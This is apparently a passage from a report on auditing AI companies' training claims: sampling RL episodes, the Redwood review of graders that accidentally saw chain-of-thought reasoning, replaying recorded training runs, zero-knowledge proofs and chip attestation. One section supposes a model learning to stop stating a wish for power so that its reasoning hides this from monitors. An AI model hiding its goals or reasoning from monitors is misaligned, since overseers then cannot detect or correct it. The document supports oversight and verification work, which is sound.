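Suppose a training run has 100 kinds of task, and the fault affects every episode in three of them. An auditor picks ten kinds at random and reads ten episodes of each. The chance of picking at least one faulty kind is

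1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 27 percent.

The auditor has still read 100 episodes, but most of the reading was wasted. If one episode is enough to show whether its kind is faulty, the other nine of that kind add no information.

Stratified sampling takes advantage of clustering. The auditor divides the episodes into groups, or strata, and checks some from every group. In this example, checking one episode from each of the 100 kinds would be certain to find the fault.

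Stratifying helps most with rare faults. Anthropic's smallest error affected only requests for long reports on misuse. If such requests made up 0.05 percent of all episodes and one in five of them had the fault, it would affect 0.01 percent of episodes overall. Fourteen random checks within that group would find the fault about 96 percent of the time. Fourteen checks in each of 100 groups would take 1,400 checks, compared with 30,000 for a simple random sample.

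The auditor has to choose groups that match the way errors arise. Grouping by kind of task makes sense because separate teams often write the code for separate tasks. Grouping by stage of training also makes sense because the smallest error came mostly near the end, where Redwood thinks it could have had more influence on the finished model. These groups may not help much if errors follow some other pattern, such as all coming from one faulty server. The list of groups also has to be complete, like the list of data behind an exclusion claim.

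Some pressure on the model's reasoning comes from outside reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that filters that could see the chain of thought screened some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning examples. Early in training, the model also learned from transcripts of older models. Those models had learned from still older ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An auditor could check every reinforcement learning episode and find none of this.

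### What Redwood could and could not judge

OpenAI showed a draft of its report to Redwood Research before publishing, and Redwood mostly agreed with it. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading had probably not made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Redwood wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

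OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI's score for how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

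Redwood accepts this as moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but not against a small but important one. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3 percent of the time anyway, so the comparison could easily miss a 1 percent effect from seeing the reasoning.

Redwood gives an example of what might have gone unnoticed. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, the model mentioned that it wanted power, and the grader lowered its score only in those episodes. The model might learn to stop saying so, with no change in the rest of its reasoning or in its monitoring score. Redwood thinks this kind of suppression is unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3 percent. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they also thought it unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

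Those episodes would make up 1.5 percent × 0.1 percent of the total, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives a share ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) An auditor sampling at random from the whole run would need about 200,000 checks to find one. Sampling only from the episodes that the faulty grader had scored would reduce that to about 3,000.

Whether so few episodes could change a model depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI did not publish because it is commercially sensitive. Redwood calls the size the most important fact missing from the report. It gives the example of a hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1 percent of the affected episodes, the model would have trained on about 1.5 billion tokens under that pressure, which might be more than in almost any published experiment on the question.

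OpenAI ran its own experiments, and all but one applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model did. Redwood finds them convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a rare habit, such as mentioning a hidden goal, might disappear much faster, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test that next.

How convincing the report is therefore depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood thinks it looks very reasonable to someone who assumes the missing facts are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people. An embedded assessor who could see the size of the run might settle part of the question without publishing the number. Redwood's review was useful even without that access, because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions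 before publishing.

### Sincere claims need checking too

There is no sign that either company meant to deceive anyone about this. Both disclosed errors that outsiders would have struggled to discover, and both wanted the claim to be true because they use the chain of thought to watch for misbehaviour. They still made the errors, and the first correction for Opus 4.6 was badly incomplete.

A company that wants to find its own mistakes can draw the sample itself with an ordinary random number generator. Its engineers can help the inspector divide the tasks into sensible groups. Random sampling would also work for checking many other claims about training, including whether graders followed the company's stated principles. Auditors can also use it to choose which parts of a training run to replay.

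It would help if companies published how many episodes they checked along with the claim. Readers can't tell from "We do not train on the chain of thought" how large an unnoticed error might be. If the company adds that it checked 3,000 random episodes and found none in which a grader could see the reasoning, they can conclude that any such error probably affects less than 0.1 percent of episodes.

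## Replaying parts of a recorded training run

An auditor can also check random samples of the computation. The auditor loads an early checkpoint from a company's training record, trains it on the data that the record lists next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two match, the training recorded for that stretch does produce those weights, which a signature alone cannot establish.

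### How a replay works

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, set out the procedure for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. It has five phases:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the starting weights, the settings and the data, and publish hashes of them.
2. During training, the trainer records a hash for every step and saves a checkpoint every few steps.
3. When training ends, the trainer seals the record by publishing the root of a Merkle tree that covers all the steps.
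4. A random draw then selects the steps to check.
5. The auditor loads the last checkpoint before each selected step, recomputes from there and compares the results with the record.

Each checkpoint has to contain the weights, the state of the random number generator and, for most training programs, the running averages of recent adjustments, which affect the size of the next one. An auditor who restored only the weights would get a different result even if the developer had been honest.

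To see what a replay can catch, suppose a company trained a model that predicts y as w × x, using squared error and a step size of 0.1. The record lists four examples, but at step 3 the company secretly used y = 2.5 instead of 2.

| Step | Example in the record | Weight before | Recorded weight after | Auditor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1, y = 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | x = 2, y = 2 | 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
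| 3 | x = 1, y = 2 | 1.08 | 1.364 | 1.264 |
| 4 | x = 1, y = 1 | 1.364 | 1.2912 | 1.2912 |

Only step 3 fails the replay. Step 4 starts from the wrong weight, but the company computed that step correctly from there, so its replay matches the record. The false example has affected the final weight, but an auditor who never replays step 3 will not find it.

The chance of finding undeclared data therefore depends on how many training steps used it. Books3, for example, would make up about 0.14 percent of the tokens in a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. If the company shuffled these pirated books evenly through the run, nearly every step would include some of their text, and replaying a single step exactly would probably expose them. If the company trained on them in one block, the auditor would need about 2,200 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding that block. To be sure of passing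 the replay checks, the company would have to include the books in the record, where the auditor could search for them.

Replay can also help an honest company. If its engineers logged the wrong version of a dataset, the replay will not match the recorded run, and they can look for the mistake.

### Why the commitment comes first

The company must finish its record before anyone chooses which steps to replay. If it knew that the auditor would replay step 2, it could compute that step honestly and cheat at step 3. If it could still edit the record after the choice, it could repair the chosen steps or look for other data that gives the same weights.

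Neither side should control which parts of the run are drawn for replay. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, the choice depends on a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. Xia and colleagues propose using a public source of random numbers, although their prototype generated its own. The company should also get only one draw for each run. Otherwise it could seal several slightly different records and present the one with the most convenient draw.

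Drawing in stages saves storage, which matters for large models, whose checkpoints can each take up terabytes. Under *SciCheck*, the scientist commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data, keeps the stretches that the draw selects and deletes the rest. Companies often pretrain on most of their data only once, so they would need to do this more than once per pass.

Xia and colleagues tried a complete audit on a model with 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned for 100 steps. They deliberately falsified the recorded loss at step 19 and the recorded update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditor's program checked steps from a random draw of ten. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replayed one was about 0.085. Separate checks targeting steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults.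 The random audit took about two and a half minutes, compared with six for the training, so replay saves little time on such a short run.

They also tried checking odd-looking steps more often, as an organic certifier might do with risky farms. In 200-step runs, the 15 percent of steps with the strangest figures for loss and update size included 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In a related test on a smaller model, this targeting cut audit time by 49 to 67 percent for wrong learning rates but raised it by 38 percent for skipped updates. Because the trainer supplies the figures that make a step look odd, an auditor should still choose some steps purely at random.

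### From proving ownership to checking data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay mainly so that the owner of a stolen model could prove who had trained it, and so that a company that outsources training could confirm that its contractors had done the work. The trainer keeps intermediate weights and the order of the data, and a verifier recomputes selected steps. A thief has only the finished model, and the paper argued that working backwards from it to a believable history would take at least as much computation as training.

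Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. This problem is harder because the company that trained the model is the one that might fake the record. It has the true record to start from, and it may be willing to spend more on a fake than it spent on the training. Shavit defined the requirements for a solution but left finding one as an open problem.

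Other researchers had shown that dishonest trainers could forge records that passed the early schemes. In response, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed two new checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

Under one safeguard, the company must derive its random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the shuffled order of the data, from hashes of the data itself. This removes most of its freedom to choose the seed. Changing even one character in the dataset later would change the seed, and with it the starting weights and the whole order. If the company substituted a more respectable dataset after training, the order derived from it would not match the checkpoints.

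The other check relies on the fact that a model does especially well on texts it has just been trained on, an effect that soon weakens. Suppose that, before a stretch of training, a model has a loss of 3.10 both on the texts in that stretch and on comparable texts the company held back. Just afterwards, the loss is 3.01 on the trained texts and 3.07 on the others, a gap of 0.06. A few checkpoints later, the gap has shrunk to 0.03. If the record is true, the gap for each stretch should usually be largest at the checkpoint right after it.

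This test takes little computation because the verifier runs the model without training it. Sampling 1 percent of the data took about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues found the pattern in their own model with 124 million weights and in open models with up to 1 billion. The test was good at exposing a company that had skipped some of the data it claimed to use.

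Choi and colleagues' method is much worse at exposing additions to the training data, because the verifier cannot test the model's memory of a text that nobody disclosed. A large addition may be revealed by an unusually large change in the weights, but they say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. Exclusion claims such as "not trained on your chats" are about additions, and an exact replay is better suited to checking them because any extra text in the replayed step will almost always change the result.

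### Why two chips disagree

A replay is easiest to judge if honest training always gives exactly the same weights, but different types of chip often give different weights. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101.

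*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why the order varies. A chip divides each large calculation among many small processors that work at the same time. Types of chip differ in their number of processors and memory speed, so they add the pieces in different orders. The rounding errors build up over many steps, so two chips that start with the same random seed and the same data in the same order can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make quite different predictions.

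The hashes of two such models will not match. The auditor can instead accept any result that is close enough, but the tolerance is hard to set. Honest trainers will fail the check if it is too narrow, and widening it gives dishonest trainers room to change the model without detection.

The alternative is to remove the differences. Xia and colleagues used the same type of chip for training and replay and forced it to add numbers in a fixed order. They exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps they tried, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For 7-billion-weight models, training took 13 to 50 percent longer, with the largest slowdown on long texts. The fixed order caused nearly all of the slowdown, and computing and storing the hashes added less than 1 percent.

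Srivastava and colleagues found a way for the auditor to use a different type of chip from the trainer's. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and then rounds, which removes most of the discrepancies between chips. Where a number falls close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it. The method produced exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, but only on small models, the largest with 117 million weights.

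A third approach is to write the basic operations so that every chip does them in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library for this called RepOps, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) used it for an entire pretraining run. The project released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary processor, an Apple computer or a consumer graphics card. However, the main calculations ran several times slower than usual. Partly for this reason, the model trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores lower on benchmarks.

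Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a suspicious auditor repeats the trainer's whole run. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes from earlier checkpoints, halving the range each time, until they find the first one that differs. With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then recomputes only the short stretch from the previous checkpoint to that one to see who was wrong, which also protects the trainer from a false accusation. *Verde* uses a similar referee between several trainers, at least one of whom must be honest. Repeating a whole run is far too expensive for routine audits of the largest models, but a court could use the same method to settle a disagreement over a single replayed stretch.

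### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) shift most of the work from the verifier to the trainer. They want machine learning researchers to be able to trust each other's results without repeating expensive training. A program on the trainer's own machines builds a certificate while the model trains, and a verifier can later check the certificate on a single ordinary processor core.

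For each update, the program records a sketch of the weights before and after, along with hashes of the data and of the running averages. A sketch is a set of sums that is much smaller than the weights themselves. Suppose three weights are 2, 5 and 1, and the program multiplies them by the fixed numbers 3, 1 and 4. The sketch is

3 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 15.

Changing any one weight changes the total. A cheat could keep the total at 15 by changing two weights, for instance so that the three become 3, 2 and 1. With two suitable sums, the cheat would have to change all three weights. A real sketch uses many sums for each row of weights, so a change either shows up in the sketch or has to affect many weights, which makes the change easier to find by checking weights at random.

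The program signs each record and includes the previous record's hash in it, so nobody can remove or reorder an update without breaking the chain. Each signing key works only once.

After writing a record, the program uses the record's hash to generate a random number that decides whether to replay the update. In the tests, it replayed about 1 percent of updates. It runs the update again with the code that the trainer declared at the start, then compares the sketch, the running averages and one randomly chosen weight. The trainer has already committed to the result by then. The replay runs on the trainer's own chips, which avoids the problem of different chip types.

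The verifier checks the signatures and confirms that each update starts where the last one ended and that the replays passed. It then compares the released model with the sketches, and does no training at any step.

The certificate can also be used to check whether a model trained on a particular text. The program hashes every run of consecutive tokens of a set length in the training text. Someone who has an article can hash its passages the same way and look for matches in the certificate. The model trained on any passages that match, and if none match, it did not train on a copy of the article. This works better than hashing whole files, because changing one comma in a pirated novel alters only the hashes of the passages that contain the comma. The method would still miss a translation or a thorough paraphrase.

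An answer that some text was not in the training data is only as reliable as the list of that data. Replaying randomly chosen updates helps check the list, because if an update used undeclared text, the program will get a different result when it repeats the update with only the declared text.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It almost always detected added, removed and swapped training text in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Smaller changes are harder to catch. If 1 percent of updates are replayed, undeclared text in a single update has a 99 percent chance of escaping replay. If the text affects 300 updates, the chance that none of them is replayed falls to about 5 percent.

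For the model with 2 billion weights, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. That test used two chips, while companies train leading models on many thousands. Nobody has yet shown how much time and memory the certificate would add at that scale.

The guarantee's most demanding assumption is that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records, even though the trainer controls the machine it runs on. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make it hard to copy or alter, and they call some of their other protections "best-effort". They also describe a slower version that would use cryptographic proof instead of relying on this assumption. A large company with skilled engineers and a strong motive might well defeat the scrambled program, so the faster version seems better suited to a research leaderboard than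 to a lawsuit.

The verifier must also know the exact starting weights. Each run gets one registered attempt, and a trainer who abandons it fails, since otherwise a dishonest trainer could restart whenever a replay was about to expose the cheating. The verifier also needs the finished weights to check that they match the certificate. For a model offered only through a website, an embedded assessor would have to make the comparison.

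### OVIG and the choice of a tolerance

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for differences between chips' results and measures how large they are. The client is again paying for fine-tuning. The trainer commits to a checkpoint at the end of each interval, which can be 2,000 steps long. A committee then replays some of the intervals, chosen at random. The trainer pays a deposit in advance and loses some or all of it if a selected interval fails.

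To set the tolerance, the researchers ran honest training on ten types of chip and recorded the differences. They compared gradients, the slopes the training program uses to adjust each weight, because small deviations are easier to see there than in the weights. They looked at the whole spread of differences because a large change to a few weights might barely change the average. They then tripled the limits as a safety margin.

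The system detected every shortcut tested, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and secretly using less precise arithmetic. Another test simulated a trainer who knew the limits and stayed just inside them while trying to change selected predictions. This attack never succeeded with the limits in place, but without them it worked on 86 percent of the chosen examples for a language model.

Training with checks, including a five-member committee that replayed 5 percent of the intervals, took 14.3 percent more computation than training without them. Storing a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step would cut storage for a million-step run from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. But these estimates are for training only 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights, which is a very small job compared with pretraining.

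Honest trainers can also fail an audit. When Su and colleagues set the limits using one dataset and applied them to another, up to 1.1 percent of honest intervals exceeded them. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would wrongly fail an honest trainer about 24 percent of the time. Most of their other tests gave rates close to zero, so the client can largely avoid these false failures by measuring the differences again for each new kind of job. The system also requires a majority of the committee to be honest, and it does not keep the data private during an audit.

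| Work | Who replays | How they compare results | Largest test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | The client or its auditor | Exact match on one type of chip | Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights | Training takes 13 to 50% longer at 7 billion weights, before the audit |
| *OPEN-1B* | Anyone | Exact match on many types of chip | Pretraining a model with about 1 billion weights | Main calculations run several times slower |
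| Liu and Sharma | A program on the trainer's machines | Sketches, running averages and sampled weights | Training a model with 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Su and colleagues | A committee | Gradients within measured limits | Fine-tuning part of a model with 4 billion weights | 14.3% more computation, including the audit |

### Reinforcement learning

Replay is easiest for pretraining, where a company can fix the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data as it goes. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend early commitments to it.

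A company could still record each attempt at a task and commit to that record before using the attempt to change the weights. An auditor could then check a training step in three parts. The auditor would load the checkpoint that supposedly produced an attempt and check whether it assigns the text the recorded probability, then rerun the grader on the attempt and compare the scores, and finally recompute the change to the weights.

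The model's environment is harder to reproduce. A coding task in a sealed container will usually run the same way twice, but a live website may have changed by the next day. The auditor would then have to accept the recorded page or get a copy from somebody else. When thousands of attempts run at once, some also start before an update to the weights and finish after it, so the record must show which version produced each part of an attempt.

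*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a system that replays a model's recorded actions in a simulated environment and checks that each produces the recorded outcome and reward. It warns that a perfect match does not show that the claimed training procedure produced the record. A company could hand over thousands of repeatable attempts that its training program never used. The auditor also needs to recompute the weight updates, which connect the attempts to the model's weights.

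### Training outside the record

Replaying a training run tells an auditor nothing about data used to train the starting weights before the run began. Shavit suggests that companies generate starting weights with a public random number generator and a short seed. An auditor can then regenerate the weights and confirm that they had not already been trained.

A company could also train the model further after sealing the record. The auditor can catch this by hashing the model that customers use, but only with access to the servers that run it.

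Separate, secret runs are harder to find. To detect them, Shavit proposes that AI chips save a hash of the weights in their memory at random times. Inspectors would examine a random selection of chips, and the company would have to match each hash to a training run it had declared. Inspectors would also need a register of who owns which chips, because a company could otherwise train on chips they didn't know about.

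Large runs use so many chips that inspectors would not need to examine most of them. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about a thirtieth as much computation, would take about 24,000 inspections a year. The scheme requires chips that can keep such logs securely, and Shavit noted in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips companies had already bought could not. The scheme would not detect fine-tuning on a few customers' chats, because that takes too little computation.

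### Who supplies the computers

An auditor needs the company's data, code and checkpoints, as well as suitable chips. Replaying 1 percent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or 37 chips for a month. If an exact match requires the original arrangement of chips, the auditor would need to borrow a much larger cluster for a shorter time.

The company will not want to copy its most valuable files to an auditor's computers. But if the auditor uses the company's computers, the company controls the machines used to check it. Shavit proposes a neutral cluster, disconnected from the internet, that both sides have inspected and trust. The company first hands over only hashes of its files. It later loads the files themselves into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, replays the selected stretches and reports whether they match.

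Such a cluster would need new kinds of chips as AI companies adopt them. Someone would also have to pay for it and protect it from theft, since it would hold several competitors' secrets. OpenAI's embedded assessors could try a cheaper version by choosing which parts of the run to replay and watching the replay on the company's machines. This would be quite good at finding honest errors in the record, but weaker against a company willing to interfere with the result.

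### A faulty grader replays perfectly

A replay can confirm that a company ran a particular grader on particular answers, but not that the grader rewarded what the company's stated principles describe. For example, Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to graders. If the company had recorded the affected episodes and an auditor had replayed them, the replay would have repeated the mistake and produced the same scores and weights, so every check would have passed.

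Xia and colleagues likewise say their audit cannot catch harmful data that the trainer declared in advance. Someone still has to read the data and test the graders. Replay makes that inspection more useful, because an auditor who finds no grader that rewards session length will also have evidence that the graders inspected were the ones used to train the model.

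## Proving facts about training without revealing it

An auditor who replays part of a training run needs the data, code and checkpoints, which are the files an AI company least wants to share. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) points out that companies would be unwilling to give even an auditor unrestricted access. Embedded assessors get some access but must then negotiate over what they may publish.

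An outsider might be able to check some claims without seeing the files. A company could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim about hidden files is true. It could train on protected chips that sign a statement of what they ran. Or it could run the outsider's question on the data in private and return only the answer. Of the three, zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust but by far the most computation.

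### A small zero-knowledge proof

Suppose a company has two secret numbers, 3 and 4, and wants to prove that they add up to 7 without revealing either. In this example, every result is the remainder after dividing by 101, so 102 becomes 1.

1. The company commits to 3 and 4. It also picks two random numbers, say 52 and 81, commits to them and announces their sum, 32.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 10.
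3. The company multiplies each secret by 10 and adds the matching random number. It reveals the results, which are 82 and 20.
4. The auditor checks that 82 + 20 equals 32 + 10 × 7. Both come to 1.

The auditor also checks that the company computed 82 and 20 from the numbers it had committed to. An ordinary hash does not allow this check, so the company needs a commitment that lets the auditor do arithmetic on the hidden numbers.

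If the secrets really added up to 8, the company could pass only by guessing the auditor's number before announcing the sum, which would work once in 101 tries. Real proofs use a far larger range of numbers. The auditor also learns nothing about the secrets beyond their sum. The secrets could just as well have been 1 and 6, because with random numbers 72 and 61 the company would have announced and revealed the same figures.

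### From one sum to a training run

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), the research that Policharla's article summarises, define what such a proof should establish about training. It should show that a committed model came from running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset. A company could build the proof in four steps:

1. It commits to the data and the starting weights, and publishes the training algorithm.
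2. It writes each weight update as a set of equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them. For the small model in the replay example, which predicts y as w × x, the new weight must equal w − 0.1 × 2x(wx − y). If the hidden values are w = 1, x = 1 and y = 3, only a new weight of 1.4 will pass.
3. It uses the commitment to the new weights as the starting point for the next update, so nobody can swap the weights in between.
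4. It combines the proofs. Each new proof also covers the check of the one before, so an auditor who checks the last proof has checked them all.

Each update to a language model requires an enormous number of these equations. Some of the model's functions are awkward to write as equations, so the company publishes a table of their inputs and outputs and proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

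### What the proofs cost

Garg and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They trained a model with about a thousand weights on 262,144 records. Training took about one second. The proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory stage that they did not time. Most of the 70 minutes went on checking the data, and the company could reuse those checks for another model trained on the same records. The verifier needed less than half a minute.

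*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that took 22 minutes to prove one update, on 16 images, to an image model with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 15 minutes. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes a tenth of a second to check, however many updates it covers. But at 22 minutes per update, proving a single pass through 50,000 images would take 48 days.

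Later systems work on much larger models by proving less. VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning that changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one update takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the update itself.

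Researchers give several reasons why these proofs are slow. AI chips are fast because they calculate with short, rounded numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often with much longer numbers. A proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one adapter update on a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handles one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that the slowest part differed between them, so speeding up any one component would not fix them all.

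Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, which allows a rough estimate of the computation needed to prove how a frontier model was trained. If the proof took a thousand times as much computation as the training, as VeriLoRA's does, it would need about 2.7 billion chip-hours, or three years on 100,000 chips. A proof for a run that changes all the weights may need far more. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of 500,000 times as much, which would take the same chips about 1,500 years.

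Proving time can fall quickly, though. Xia and colleagues also list systems that prove which model produced an answer. One of them, zkLLM, needs about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. The company Attestable reports 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion. The two used different chips and methods, so the comparison is rough. Neither proves anything about training, which also requires proving how the weights changed.

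### Proofs for fine-tuning and for finished models

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) connects proofs of adapter training to rules about data. The company commits to every example, with its source and licence, and to a list of rules, such as a maximum number of examples from each category in one pass through the data. The proof then covers how the company chose examples, whether it kept to the limits, and how it updated the adapter. It can also hide which examples the company chose.

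Proving one update took 17 to 31 seconds, so a short job of 1,000 updates would take roughly five to nine hours. Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today. This seems plausible for adapters, but Xia and colleagues found no model size in the paper, which makes the speed hard to compare with VeriLoRA's. The proof also starts from a hash of the original model and shows nothing about how that model was trained.

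Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by testing the resulting model. The company commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then picks some text, and the company proves how well the hidden model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Without receiving the weights, an outsider could use this method to confirm the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published. Although the paper's title describes a "proof of training", the method does not show which data or graders the company used to produce the model.

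### A design for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs could work for the largest training runs if an auditor checked only random parts of them. Before training, the company would publish a hash covering its dataset, its starting weights and a detailed description of one training step. The description itself would stay secret. During training, the company would keep publishing hashes of intermediate results.

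Those hashes alone would not be enough, because a company could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The design therefore adds a device that hashes the messages passing through the network cables between servers. The auditor picks a step, the company reruns it from stored weights, and the proof shows that randomly chosen results fit both the published hashes and the network record. The proofs can also keep a running total of operations, so a company that exceeded its declared limit would fail the checks.

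Earlier proof systems convert a model's numbers to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This design checks the chips' actual rounding. It therefore can't use a standard shortcut for checking large multiplications, because the shortcut adds the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and would cause it to reject honest results. The auditor instead checks 4,605 random entries in each table of results. This would almost always catch errors in 1 percent of the entries, but it would miss errors in 0.01 percent of them 63 percent of the time.

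For a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips. They estimate that about 10,600 checks, most of them much smaller, would cost $326,000, or a third of a percent of a $100 million training budget. Making the run repeatable and hashing its results would add another 2 to 10 percent. These figures are far below the earlier estimate mainly because the auditor samples the computation instead of proving all of it.

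The complete system does not exist yet, so "possible" in the paper's title is a prediction. In the team's tests, repeatable arithmetic slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. The team lists thirteen open problems and expects a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The riskiest problem is proving how a training step calculates its weight changes in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done for a full language model. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, where developers mostly use graders, and models like DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their weights for each token.

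| Work | What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A whole training run | About 1,000 weights | 70 minutes | Built, except for an untimed preparatory stage |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | A whole run, update by update | 10 million weights | 22 minutes per update | Built |
| VeriLoRA | One adapter update | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes | Built |
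| Akgül and colleagues | A series of adapter updates and data limits | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per update | Built |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score, not its training | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds | Main operations tested |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random parts of pretraining | 405 billion weights | 7 hours on 1,024 chips per full step | Designed; times are estimates |

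### Chips that sign what they run

Trusted hardware replaces most of this mathematics with a chip's signature. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes an isolated area of a chip that attests to its starting state, its code and the integrity of its computation. A typical attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
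2. The chip hashes a program as it loads it into the isolated area, where other software on the machine cannot change it.
3. The auditor sends a random number, so the company cannot reuse an old attestation.
4. The chip signs the random number and the program's hash. The program can add hashes of the training data and the final weights.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a program they have read.

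Hardware attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust that the manufacturer has protected its keys and designed the chip without an exploitable flaw. Cloud providers sell this technology largely to keep customers who share machines from reading each other's data, but an AI company that wanted to fake a training claim might own the chips and have months of unsupervised physical access to them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access "remains substantial but is narrowing".

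*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design meant to withstand such an attacker. The AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can monitor everything that enters or leaves. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its signing key. All parties could inspect the design, and they would also have to monitor the factories that make the devices. Development could take several years, and early versions would probably also need physical inspections.

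The guarantee processors would issue a signed receipt for each piece of work. If three devices report 2 × 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²⁰ operations towards the same model, another receipt can confirm that the total was below 10²¹ operations without revealing the exact figure. Receipts could also provide good evidence that a company did no training run above some limit in a data centre, if they account for the data centre's full capacity and none belongs to such a run.

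The proposal is more cautious about stated principles, because models may not have precisely defined goals, which makes it hard to verify what goals a company trained one to follow. It suggests a company might instead show that it trained a model "in a particular way" to follow a constitution or model spec. How to verify that from the devices' records is the open problem mentioned earlier, particularly if the records must stay private. If a claim is too vague for a device to check, a person could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and take out only a conclusion, but the verifier would then rely on that person's judgement.

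### OpenMined's search of hidden training data

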